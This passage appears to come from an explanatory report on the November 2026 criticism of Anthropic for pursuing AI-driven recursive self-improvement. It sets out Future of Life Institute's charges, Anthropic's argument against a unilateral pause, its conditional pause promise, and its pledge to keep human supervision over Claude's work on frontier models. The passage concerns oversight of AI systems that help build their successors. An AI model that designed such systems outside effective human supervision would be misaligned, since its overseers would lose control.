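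Some critics object to companies using AI to build its successors at all. On November 18, public figures including the psychologist Steven Pinker and several founders of AI companies signed a statement against Anthropic. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes the statement's call to reject the company's "reckless bid for technological dominance". Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that recursive self-improvement was its competitive advantage. The institute also criticised Anthropic for abandoning, earlier in the year, its promise to pause unsafe development.

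The charge of inconsistency has some merit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in September that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and METR's estimate suggests that the company was by then improving its models about twice as fast as before. In its June essay, Anthropic responded to the demand that it stop by arguing that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead and the world would gain little. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. In its November filing, it added that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, and that it is considering a change to its safety policy to guarantee this.

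Whether that answer is adequate depends on how much one company's restraint would influence the others, and neither side offers much evidence on that. The conditional promise is also hard to test, because nobody has yet built a system for verifying a pause. Anthropic itself says that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continued while the others stopped could take the lead.
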